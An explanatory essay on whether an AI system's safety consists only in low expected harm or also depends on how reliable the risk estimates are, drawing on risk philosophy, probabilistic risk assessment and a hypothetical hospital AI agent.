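# What it would mean for an AI system to be safe rather than merely low in expected harm

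## What risk, expected harm and uncertainty mean

Safety engineers, risk analysts and philosophers of technology disagree about what makes a machine, a drug or a power plant safe. Many of them measure danger by expected harm, which they calculate by multiplying the severity of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results. Some consider a thing safe when this sum is low, while others think safety requires more. The disagreement now matters to developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they must decide whether a new model is fit for release and defend that decision to outsiders.

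Suppose a developer has built an AI agent that runs hospitals' computer systems. Its staff list the ways the agent could hurt patients, estimate the probability of each, and calculate an expected harm of one death per thousand years of operation, which they call low. A hospital director may accept this as the best estimate anyone could make today and still refuse to call the agent safe. The staff tested it for three weeks in two hospitals that work differently from hers, and nobody can tell her whether their list is complete. She doubts that the estimate settles whether the agent is safe, even though she has no higher one to propose.

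### Five senses of "risk"

Part of the trouble lies in the word "risk", which people use for several different things. The philosopher Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, separates five common technical senses and illustrates them with smoking:

1. An unwanted event that may or may not occur. Lung cancer is a risk that smokers run.
2. The cause of such an event. Smoking is itself a health risk.
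3. The probability of such an event. The risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life may be as high as 50%.
4. The statistical expectation value of such events, meaning their probability multiplied by a measure of how bad they are. The total risk from smoking is higher than that from any other cause that risk analysts have studied.
5. The fact that someone decides with known probabilities. Doctors know the odds of smoking-related diseases so well that the choice whether to smoke counts as a "decision under risk".

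Professional risk analysts usually use "risk" to mean the expectation value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), that usage entered their field with the Reactor Safety Study, an influential 1975 report, and some analysts now regard it as the only correct one. The expectation value is also what the developer and the hospital director are arguing about. The rest of this report calls it "expected harm" and uses "risk" in the loose everyday sense that harm may or may not occur.

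A pan of hot oil on the stove is a hazard, a property of a system or situation that could lead to harm. Harm is damage to something people want to protect, such as the cook's hand, and its severity is how bad the damage is. Suppose that in a year of cooking there is a 1 in 100 chance of a burn that keeps the cook off work for three days, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fire that keeps the cook off work for 200 days. The expected harm is then 0.01 × 3 + 0.0001 × 200, or 0.05 lost working days a year, which is an average over many cooks or many years.

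The sum also requires someone to choose a common scale for severity. Analysts often count deaths, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and a different measure of severity yields a different measure of risk. On a scale of deaths, the burned hand counts as zero, and an AI agent that leaks patients' records but never kills anyone would have an expected harm of zero. The choice of scale therefore partly determines the result before anyone estimates a probability.

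### Known and unknown probabilities

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is not known in advance, classifies decisions by what the chooser knows. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) illustrates this with two examples. A gambler at a roulette table knows every possible outcome and its probability, and so decides "under risk". Someone choosing between two dinner parties lacks that knowledge, and so decides "under uncertainty". They may have no figure for the chance of a dull evening, and may not even have thought of everything that could happen at either house. Knowledge of a probability can also be partial, as when a forecaster puts the chance of rain between 0.1 and 0.4. A person with no probabilities at all decides "under ignorance".

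Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, including doubt about the probabilities themselves. It can exist where there is no danger. For example, a walker who comes across a grass snake may not know whether the species is venomous. It is not, so the walker is at no risk of being poisoned despite the uncertainty.

Strictly speaking, almost nobody decides under known probabilities. Even a roulette player has to assume that the wheel is fair. Hansson argues that analysts who treat a decision as one under risk have chosen to simplify it. This simplification does little damage for a component with a long, well-documented service history, because engineers can read its failure rate off the records. It is much harder to justify for a new type of component, whose failure rate is an expert's estimate. Even if the expert gives an exact figure, the person who receives it still does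 not know the odds, because experts have been wrong before. For an outsider, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the danger. The hospital director is in roughly this position with the developer's staff.

Bayesian decision theorists reject this division. They hold that an ideally rational person assigns a definite probability to every statement about the world, so doubt about an estimate becomes another probability to include in the calculation. Hansson replies that no human being can keep track of so many interconnected probabilities. People provisionally treat most of their uncertain beliefs as certain, and reconsider them when the stakes rise. A man who has checked a revolver will say he knows it is empty. If someone then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he will reasonably start to talk about probabilities again.

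This objection is about human limits, and a Bayesian can grant it while insisting that the single number is still the right goal. But the objection does apply to the numbers people actually produce. An engineer designing a product questions some parts and takes the reliability of the others for granted. If the developer's staff worked the same way, their figure of one death per thousand years depends on beliefs to which they never assigned a probability, and a reader can't tell from the figure which beliefs those are.

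### Safe enough, and believed to be safe

In the absolute sense, "safe" means that no harm is possible. Hardly anything is safe in this sense, since even a person who stays at home to avoid traffic can fall down the stairs. In the relative sense, which regulators use, "safe" means safe enough. The International Civil Aviation Organization defines safety as the state in which risks are "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level", a definition that Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish Transport Agency, repeats in its slides on hazard and risk.

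Ordinary speech also seems to support the relative sense of "safe". Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, found that people often use the word in the comparative form, and took this as evidence against an all-or-nothing reading. The evidence is suggestive at best, since people also call one glass emptier than another even though a glass can be completely empty. A better reason to prefer the relative sense is that if nothing is completely safe, the absolute sense cannot help anyone choose between two cars or two AI models.

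Hansson reports that, for risks of death, the most common proposals put the limit of concern at 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. He presents these as levels that people accept, which are not necessarily levels they ought to accept. What people accept also depends on what they stand to gain. A climber may find the risk of Everest worth taking without believing that the climb is safe. Similarly, a developer that calls a model's risks acceptable in view of its benefits has not thereby claimed that the model is safe.

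A limit of 1 in 100,000 is also far too low to confirm by observation. As a rough rule, epidemiologists can reliably detect an added risk only if it raises the existing rate of a disease by about a tenth or more. Coronary disease and lung cancer each have a lifetime risk of around 10%, so even the most sensitive studies may miss a substance that gives one more person in a hundred a fatal case. Hansson imagines 1,000 people exposed to a chemical that raises their rate of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%. Five more people would get lung cancer, but statisticians could not distinguish the increase from chance.

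Everyone might believe such a chemical is safe and be wrong. Objective safety concerns what a thing can in fact do, while believed safety concerns what people think about it. People can also believe that something safe is dangerous, as the walker does when he fears a harmless snake. Möller (2005), in *Analysing Safety*, concludes that a strictly objective concept of safety is out of reach, because every evaluation of risk in the systems people build and use is an estimate made with incomplete knowledge. He proposes an "intersubjective" concept instead, which comes as close to the objective ideal as the state of knowledge allows. That seems right about what anyone is in a position to assert, but experts can still agree that a chemical is safe and be wrong, since the five extra patients have cancer whatever the experts agreed.

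People looking at the same object may disagree about whether anyone knows it is safe. In the NASA memorandum *Detangling Safety Knowledge with Contextualism*, Chen (2025) describes a car buyer, John, who reads the reviews, studies the crash tests, picks a clunky but reliable car and says he knows it is safe. Jeanine, an engineer who designed one part of the car's safety system, says he does not know that. She says she does not know it either, because she does not fully understand how her part fits in with the rest of the vehicle.

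Chen's solution is that the meaning of "know" depends on the speaker's context. To know that the car is safe is to have ruled out the relevant ways it might not be, and an engineer counts more of them as relevant than a buyer does, so both can be speaking truly. Neither has said that the car is dangerous or disputed its crash statistics, so their disagreement is of the same kind as the one between the developer and the hospital director. Chen thinks one purpose of safety regulation is to give regulators and manufacturers a common standard for such claims.

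### Safe against what?

Hansson uses the example of a bridge to ask how far a designer's responsibility extends. Engineers have traditionally been responsible for little more than keeping a bridge from collapsing, but people can get killed at a bridge that stands for a century. They climb its arches, dive from it and drop things on the boats below. Criminals use its dark corners, and some people jump from it to end their lives. Designers can often solve problems that later users cannot, which is a reason to give them broad responsibility. But no designer can foresee every use and misuse, and it is hard to hold people responsible for what they could not have foreseen. Hansson leaves the scope of responsibility open and treats it as separate from the question of what it means to be safe against a specified harm.

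General-purpose AI models have many more uses than a bridge, so there is more disagreement about which harms their safety should cover. Some researchers reserve the term "AI safety" for preventing catastrophes, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control to future systems. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for a much broader usage, in which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. These harms include biased decisions, invasions of privacy and misinformation as well as engineered pandemics. They also reject defining the field as a branch of safety engineering, because that would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, and much work on regulation.

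They argue that a good concept of AI safety should explain why the research now under that name belongs together, and should help to reduce harm. In their view, restricting the concept to catastrophes does not explain the research well, since most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. For example, a language model writes hate speech for the same reason it writes bomb instructions, which is that its training data contained such things. The restriction would also do less to reduce harm, because researchers would pass over useful work on everything short of a catastrophe.

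One worry about defining the field broadly is that researchers will neglect the worst outcomes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, and would still attract funding and attention if it reduces harm more effectively than other work. This assumes that funders can make the comparison. To weigh a project on biased hiring against one on human extinction, they need to estimate how likely extinction is and how much the project would lower the odds, and such probabilities are among the least well known. The broad definition may still be better, but it depends on estimates whose reliability is in question. It also defines a field of research, so it does not specify how little harm a particular system must threaten before anyone may call it safe.

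Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, examine how the word "safety" came to cover so much. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of ideas connected with harm. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. The word has since spread "horizontally" to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work, and "vertically" to milder acts, including unintentional ones. Fearnley and Habli use the dominant industry definition of safety as their baseline, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment.

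Compared with that baseline, they find that safety in AI has spread horizontally to new kinds of harm, namely systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertically to effects on mood and emotional wellbeing, such as the anxiety of people who rely too heavily on a chatbot. Counting existential risk as a new kind of harm is open to challenge, because the death of everyone is plainly a harm to human health. They count it as new because the term also covers the loss of human agency and of humanity's capacity to create value, which failures of bridges and boilers did not threaten.

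Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the widening of "safety" is progress. It encourages assessors to look at a fuller range of harms and pushes developers to state which ones they mean. It can also make the word cover too much. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". Developers' definitions also differ in scope, so a claim that a model is safe means little unless the developer names the harms it covers.

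Naming the harms does not remove the hospital director's doubt. A developer that counts only catastrophes has no series of past catastrophes from which to estimate how often they happen. A developer that counts unfair rejections by a hiring model can tally thousands of decisions, but, as Hansson points out for engineering in general, even a failure rate well supported by experience may not hold in a new setting. The next employer will have different applicants and perhaps a newer version of the model. Whichever harms a developer counts, someone has to estimate their probabilities, and it is still unsettled whether the reliability of those estimates is part of what "safe" means.

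## The case for treating safety as low expected harm

On one view, the hospital director's doubt has no bearing on whether the agent is safe, unless it leads someone to revise the estimate. A system is safe when its expected harm is below an acceptable level, and nothing else counts. If the system can cause n different harms, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ and severities s₁ to sₙ, it is safe when

p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ < L

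where L is the acceptable level. Whoever applies the test has to state how much use the probabilities cover, since an agent that causes 0.001 deaths a year in one hospital will cause one death a year in a thousand similar hospitals. One system is safer than another when its sum is lower. Doubt about a probability gets no separate entry, and Baron (2017), in *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory*, argues that the theory does not need one.

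### How analysts estimate the sum

The usual method is probabilistic risk assessment, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first developed for power plants in the 1970s. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024), analysts first choose an outcome to prevent, such as damage to a reactor's core. They then list the "initiating events" that could lead to it, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimate how often each occurs. For each initiating event they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a protective system could work or fail. Every path ends in either a safe recovery or core damage.

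The same method works for the hospital agent. Suppose it orders a dangerous overdose four times a year. The pharmacy's software should block such orders but misses 1 in 20. A pharmacist reads the orders that get through and misses 1 in 20 of those. In 9 out of 10 cases where a patient receives an overdose, a nurse notices the symptoms in time and the patient recovers. Half of the remaining patients die.

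| Path | Calculation | Times per year | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software blocks the order | 4 × 0.95 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Software misses it, pharmacist stops it | 4 × 0.05 × 0.95 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Both miss it, nurse notices in time | 4 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.9 | 0.009 | 0 |
| All three miss it | 4 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

Overdoses therefore cause an expected 0.0005 deaths a year, or one every 2,000 years. If the agent's other mistakes, such as cancelling urgent scans, add another 0.0005, the total is the developer's figure of one death every 1,000 years.

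Analysts can break down a figure like the software's 1 in 20 with a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to the smaller failures that could produce it. The software might miss an overdose because nobody entered a limit for that drug (3 in 100) or because the patient's recorded weight is wrong (2 in 100). Analysts estimate the pharmacist's and nurse's error rates from their training, procedures and working conditions. Each figure also has to account for earlier failures, because a pharmacist who has come to trust the software may read the orders it passes less carefully.

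Risk estimates for nuclear plants become less certain as they get closer to actual harm. The uncertainty about the probability of core damage is relatively small, because engineers understand a reactor's protective systems well. It is harder to estimate how much radioactive material would escape, and harder still to estimate deaths and economic losses, which depend on things like the wind. Calculating expected harm requires these estimates of deaths and losses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns that its results "can't be reduced to a single number", and reports a range of possible outcomes with a distribution of frequencies for each. When it regulates, the NRC combines these figures with engineers' judgement. So someone can rely heavily on probabilistic risk assessment without thinking that safety is just low expected harm.

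### Comparing options and spending money

People still want a single number because they have to choose. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) points out that people cannot avoid risk altogether and can only choose between risks. Expected harm puts very different options on one scale, such as driverless cars and human drivers, or the agent and the staff it would replace. Suppose those staff cause 0.01 deaths a year through the same kinds of mistake. If the director turns down the agent because its developer's list may be incomplete, she needs to justify choosing an option with ten times as many deaths on the best estimate anyone has.

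Summing expected harms also shows trade-offs that a list of precautions would not. If a second pharmacist checked every order and halved the number of overdoses that get past the pharmacy, that would save 0.00025 lives a year. But if the extra check caused 0.001 deaths a year by delaying urgent drugs, it would make patients less safe.

Defenders also argue that the view directs money to where it saves the most lives. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected estimates for 587 ways of preventing early death in the United States. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for measures against injuries, and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances. In a 1997 report for the NCPA, a think tank, Tengs examined the 185 measures for which she had national figures. Together they cost $21.4 billion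 a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would have saved 1,230,000.

The law professor Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, replied that much of this money was never being spent, so it could not be reallocated. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental, and the Environmental Protection Agency had put only 11 of those into effect. Yet Tengs had testified that the study assumed zero implementation for only 20 of the 185. By Heinzerling's count, the calculation therefore included spending on at least 59 measures that no agency had ever required. The study also left out every benefit except quantified lives saved.

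The missing money undermines Tengs's totals more than her principle. Someone with a fixed budget who wants only to save as many years of life as possible should still buy the cheapest years first. The missing benefits are a more general problem, because people who allocate money by adding up harms can direct it only towards harms that somebody has counted.

Minimising expected deaths is also a fairly reliable way to minimise actual deaths when there are many accidents. Hansson gives the example of a region with an expected 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many crashes, chance largely evens out, so about 100 more people will actually die each year if belts are optional. That assurance is missing from a single choice between a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 50 people and a 1 in 10 chance of killing one. The first option has the lower expected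 harm, at 0.05 deaths against 0.1, but whoever takes it cannot know that fewer people will die.

A defender can answer that regulators make many such choices and should apply one rule to all of them. Hansson accepts this for cases like car safety equipment. But he adds that some harms, such as nuclear war, are too large for any number of other decisions to balance out.

### The argument from expected utility

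Another argument for the view does not rely on the long run. In expected-utility theory, the value of an uncertain prospect is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that people choose as if they were maximising such an average if their preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two prospects, they prefer one or are indifferent.
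- Transitivity: if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- Continuity: if they prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as B. This rules out treating any outcome as infinitely bad.
- Independence: if they prefer A to B, they also prefer a gamble that offers A to an otherwise identical gamble that offers B.

These conditions don't yet justify using expected harm, because they allow people to value outcomes however they like. Someone could meet all four and still think that the thousandth death in an accident is worse than the first. The defender also has to assume that harms to different people add up and that each death counts the same however many other people die.

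The main support for adding comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences and society's preferences meet the four conditions, and that society prefers one prospect to another whenever everyone in it does. Then the value of an outcome for society must be a weighted sum of its values for the individuals. In the utilitarian approach, as *Assessing risky social situations* describes it, the weights are equal, and adding up everyone's expected utility gives the same result as calculating the expected total.

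All of these premises can be challenged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that since the 1950s economists have produced cases in which it seems reasonable to depart from expected utility. Even within one life, twice as many years are not always twice as good. Economists often judge treatments by the expected years of healthy life they give, and Thoma (2024), in *Cost‐Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions*, argues that this imposes risk neutrality on patients who may not be risk-neutral. A patient might prefer four certain years to a coin toss between ten years and none, even though the coin toss gives five years on average.

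### Who decides what is acceptable

None of these arguments gives a value for L, the acceptable level. Under the usual industry definition of safety, freedom from unacceptable risk, society sets that level. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines a tolerable risk as one that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values, and uses "acceptable" to mean the same thing. Drafters can also consider what is achievable and what it costs, and they should review the level when technology improves. A saw without a blade guard could therefore have been safe in 1950 and be unsafe now, even if it injures people just as often.

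The industry definition is compatible with the expected-harm view but does not require it. ISO/IEC call risk a "combination" of probability and severity but do not say to multiply them, and they want drafters to state what is acceptable with respect to both. A drafter could apply the definition correctly while accepting a likely small accident and rejecting an unlikely disaster with the same expected harm.

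Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, applies the same definition to harm caused by the use of AI. Habli accepts that risk is technically the product of likelihood and severity. But he denies that it is an objective quantity, since it depends on things that are hard to quantify, such as how people will use a tool. He thinks whether a risk is acceptable is a social question, which the people affected, or representatives they trust, should help to settle. The developer's staff can calculate a rate of one death per thousand years, but if Habli is right, they can't decide on their own that this is low enough.

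### Ten deaths or ten thousand

Suppose a town of 10,000 people must choose between two chemical plants. One has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a leak that kills 10 residents. The other has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of an explosion that kills all 10,000. Both have an expected harm of 0.01 deaths a year, so on the expected-harm view they are equally safe.

Many people would disagree with treating safety as low expected harm. Kaplan and Garrick call it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, because that equates an unlikely disaster with a likely small accident. They define risk as the whole curve showing how probable each level of damage is, and say that one curve is not enough when the probabilities are themselves uncertain.

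A defender can reply that if the leak is equally likely to kill any resident, each resident has the same chance of dying from either plant, 1 in 1,000,000 a year. Residents who care only about their own survival have no reason to prefer one plant, and it is hard to see how the town as a whole could have a reason that none of its members has. But residents also care about what they would leave behind. The leak would leave 9,990 people to look after the orphans and run the town, while the explosion would leave nobody. The defender can count that loss as a further harm, which makes the explosion worse, and concede only that the number of deaths was too crude a measure of severity.

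The defender could instead give extra weight to large accidents, for example by squaring the number of deaths. The leak then scores 0.001 × 10², or 0.1, and the explosion scores 0.000001 × 10,000², or 100. This is still a sum of probability times severity, but the result now depends heavily on a weight that can't be determined from accident records. Squaring makes the explosion's score 1,000 times the leak's, while raising the number of deaths to the power of 1.2 makes it only about four times the leak's.

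Giving disasters extra weight also leads to more deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death with a 1 in 100,000 chance of 50. Someone who weights each outcome by the square of its death toll must prefer the first, although it has twice the expected deaths. A regulator who made thousands of choices this way would probably allow more deaths than one who minimized expected deaths. A defender of the expected-harm view who weights disasters this way has to give up the claim that the rule saves the most lives.

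A regulator can also leave the severities unchanged and set separate limits for large accidents. Engineers do this with an FN curve, which, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains, shows the probability of exceeding each number of deaths. The regulator draws a limit line on the same graph and rejects any system whose curve rises above it. Suppose the limit for accidents that kill N or more people is 0.1/N² a year. For 10 deaths the limit is 1 in 1,000, so the plant with the leak just passes. For 10,000 deaths it is 1 in a billion, which the other plant exceeds by a factor of 1,000.

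Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that such lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. They prefer to minimise "expected disutility", the average harm from accidents. A hypothetical example using the limit above supports them. A ferry service that kills one person about every ten years, ten people about once in 1,000 years and 100 people once in 100,000 years just passes. A dam whose only possible accident kills 100 people once in 50,000 years fails. Yet the ferry service has about 55 times the dam's expected deaths, and it is still worse if the number of deaths in each accident is squared to give large accidents more weight.

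Setting separate limits also concedes more than weighting does, because a system with low expected harm must then pass a second test to count as safe.

### Who bears the harm

A total also doesn't show who gets hurt. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory that only one available repairman can fix. If he goes in, he has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion just after he finishes. The alternative is to release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending him would lead to fewer expected deaths, 0.9 rather than 10. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send him, because doing so would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

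Nine extra deaths is a lot to accept for the sake of fairness to one man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a closer case, a choice between exposing one person to a 90% chance of death and exposing 100 people to a 1% chance each. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1. Here it seems quite reasonable to accept the slightly higher expected total to avoid condemning one person to almost certain death.

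The people who bear a risk may also differ from those who benefit from it. Hansson describes a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to Swedes as a whole outweigh its total health risks. The neighbours bear all of those risks but get a much smaller share of the benefits. The factory still passes a standard risk-benefit analysis, which compares only the totals.

Hansson looks for a rule that protects each person exposed to risk. If every risk had to bring the person who bears it a benefit that outweighs it, nobody could drive, because a stranger's driving does nothing for the pedestrians it endangers. But people can exchange risks, each accepting the others' driving in return for being free to drive. More generally, they can accept a social system of risk-taking that works to everyone's advantage. That condition alone would still allow one class to do all the dangerous work while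 being only slightly better off than it would be outside society, so Hansson adds that the system must also be equitable.

A defender of the expected-harm view can reply that this concerns justice, not safety, because a factory that poisons a poor district is no more dangerous than one that poisons a rich district equally badly. They are right about the factories, but a system can still be safe for some people and unsafe for others. Suppose the hospital treats 20,000 patients a year, and all of the agent's expected harm, 0.001 deaths, falls on 200 newborns, whose doses depend on their exact weight. The average patient's chance of dying from the agent's mistakes is 1 in 20 million, but a newborn's is 1 in 200,000. By the common limit of 1 in 1,000,000, the agent is safe for the average patient but unsafe for the newborns.

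The defender can address this by calculating a separate sum for each group and requiring each to be low. Safety then no longer depends on the total, and someone has to choose how finely to divide the patients. Habli goes further and considers it counterproductive to assess safety separately from fairness. Separate sums also make the estimates less reliable, because 200 newborns give a developer far fewer cases to learn from than 20,000 patients do.

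## Why the reliability of the estimate may be part of safety

Suppose the hospital agent's developer estimates the same chance of death for newborns as for other patients, but has only about a hundredth as many cases on which to base the newborns' estimate. On the expected-harm view, both groups are equally safe. The philosophers Möller, Hansson and Peterson (2006) argue instead, in *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk*, that how safe people are depends partly on how well anyone knows the danger they face. If so, the newborns are less safe than the other patients, even though their estimated risk is the same.

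### Harm, probability, uncertainty and control

Möller, Hansson and Peterson consider four things that safety might depend on: harm, probability, epistemic uncertainty and control. Harm and probability are easy to accept, since a system becomes less safe if the harm it could cause becomes more severe or more likely. But an unwanted outcome must be severe enough before it concerns safety. People who buy lottery tickets usually lose their money, but nobody calls a lottery unsafe for that reason.

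They leave control out because it makes a plant safer or less safe only by changing the probability of an accident, which is already on the list. People control a danger to the extent that their actions reliably change how likely or how severe the harm is, and many people feel safer when they have control. But a nuclear plant whose poorly trained staff have to make frequent decisions is less safe than one that runs almost automatically, even though its staff have more control. Good training would not always help. If a plant had very little automation, even excellent staff could not make adjustments as fast as a machine, so accidents would be more likely.

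Möller, Hansson and Peterson keep epistemic uncertainty in their account of safety. A year earlier, Möller had complained that people who define safety as the inverse of risk leave out the gaps in their knowledge. Suppose an old anaesthetic has killed one patient in 100,000 over many millions of operations. A new one has been tried on 10,000 people without a death, and experts estimate that it will also kill one in 100,000. A patient who asks for the safer drug will probably want the old one, because its death rate is better established. Möller, Hansson and Peterson also point out that engineers often add an extra barrier against an accident even when they think it extremely unlikely to be needed.

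Engineers' use of the barrier is weak evidence because it has a simpler explanation. They may add it only to make harm less probable, since they know that they make mistakes and that unlikely things sometimes happen, and they care a great deal about preventing deaths.

The argument against including control also applies to uncertainty. A critic can say that a shaky estimate makes a drug less safe only if harm turns out to be more probable once the doubt is taken into account. For the new anaesthetic, ten thousand patients without a death are consistent with a death rate as high as 30 in 100,000, but the true rate can't be far below 1 in 100,000 because it can't be less than zero. Averaging over these possibilities may well give a figure above 1 in 100,000. To show that uncertainty matters in its own right, Möller, Hansson and Peterson need an example of two systems that are equally likely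 to cause harm after every doubt has gone into the estimate, but where one is safer than the other.

They also propose formal versions of "safer than", which require a measure of uncertainty. One kind is the range of probabilities that the evidence leaves open, such as 0.9 to 1.1 deaths in 100,000 for the old drug and 0.1 to 30 for the new one. The other kind weights every possible probability by how plausible or reliable it is. The comparison is easy if one drug is at least as good in severity, probability and uncertainty, and better in at least one. It is much harder if the new drug has half the estimated death rate but a far wider range. Someone then has to decide how much extra probability of death to accept for a more reliable estimate, and philosophers have not agreed on how to decide this.

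### Lifeboats for an unsinkable ship

Hansson makes the case for uncertainty with an imaginary ship. The builders of the Titanic divided its hull into sixteen compartments, four of which could fill with water without danger. People therefore believed that it was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Hansson supposes that a shipbuilder now produces a convincing plan for a ship that really is unsinkable. According to a risk analysis, the chance of its sinking is incredibly low. Lifeboats would cost more than $1,000 million for each life they could be expected to save, and the money would save far more lives elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway. His argument has four premises:

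1. The analysis may be wrong.
2. If it is wrong, the ship may sink, and many people would die for lack of lifeboats.
3. The analysts' figures do not include the chance that the analysis is wrong.
4. Engineers should protect people against such a disaster even if the protection is not worth its cost according to those figures.

It follows that the engineer should fit the lifeboats.

Nobody could reasonably deny the first premise, but it leaves open how likely an error is. Whether the second is true depends on the kind of accident, since lifeboats would not help if the ship broke up within a minute. They are still a good precaution because they can help whatever caused the ship to sink, including a fault the analysts never considered.

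In support of the third premise, Hansson says it is difficult to see how a calculation could account for the possibility that it is itself wrong. He is right about the analysts' own calculation, but the engineer can make a second, rougher one. Suppose the lifeboats cost $10 million and would save 1,000 people if the ship sank. The analysts' figure of $1,000 million per life then implies a 1 in 100,000 chance of sinking over the ship's lifetime. The engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that the analysts are wrong, and a 1 in 10 chance that the ship will sink if they are, which adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance of sinking. The expected number of lives saved is now about one, for $10 million.

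That is a hundredth of the analysts' figure, but it may still be too much. At the median cost that Tengs and colleagues found for measures against injuries, saving someone with 40 years left to live costs about $2 million. The lifeboats would match that only if the engineer thought there was a 5% chance that the analysts were wrong.

The fourth premise is the weakest because it doesn't tell us when to stop adding safeguards. The first set of lifeboats might fail, so the same reasoning would support a second set, and then a rescue ship to follow the first ship. Hansson could answer that the engineer's 1% and 5% are made up, since nobody has meaningful probabilities for mistakes of this kind. They are guesses, but an engineer who refuses to guess still has to decide whether to buy the second set, and it is hard to see how to do that without some idea of how likely the first set is to fail.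 The ship example is a good reason to distrust the analysts' figure, but it does not yet show that safety is more than low expected harm, because an engineer who cared only about expected harm might also fit the lifeboats.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

The engineer's rough calculation has a general form, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply to catastrophes. When experts calculate the probability of a harm, they calculate how probable it is if their argument is sound. Readers want to know how probable it is, full stop. The two are related by a formula in which the vertical bar means "given that":

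P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | unsound) × P(unsound)

An argument is unsound if it contains an argument error, meaning a mistake in the theory, model or calculation behind the estimate. Suppose experts put the probability of a harm at 1 in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance of an argument error, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm if there is one. The total is then

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001099

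or about 11 in a million, which is eleven times the stated figure. More than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the experts are wrong. If they refined their analysis until the stated figure was 1 in a billion, the total would fall only from 11 in a million to 10. Halving the chance of an argument error would bring it down to 6. At this point the experts would do better to check their argument than to look for a lower number.

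The correction is large only because the experts' estimate was so low. When the stated figure is 1 in a million, almost any alternative is higher. Doubt can also lower an estimate. Someone who distrusts a calculation that puts the chance of disaster at 99% should think the chance is lower than that.

Arguments can be wrong for many reasons. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. He was wrong because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece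 of software produced figures in imperial units and another processed them as metric.

The frequency of such errors is harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also report that hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time, even though they know that a life may depend on it. Neither rate comes from safety analyses. Specialists may check those more carefully than ordinary papers or drug doses, but a safety analysis usually has many more steps than a dose calculation.

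One such analysis concerned a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared it would create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists calculated that the chance of this happening was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the probability they had calculated.

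The safety case for the collider turned out to have a flaw, although the collider itself was safe. Its premise was that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the Moon. In 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so its survival is poor evidence that planets usually do. They corrected the argument and put the chance of disaster below 1 in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original limit.

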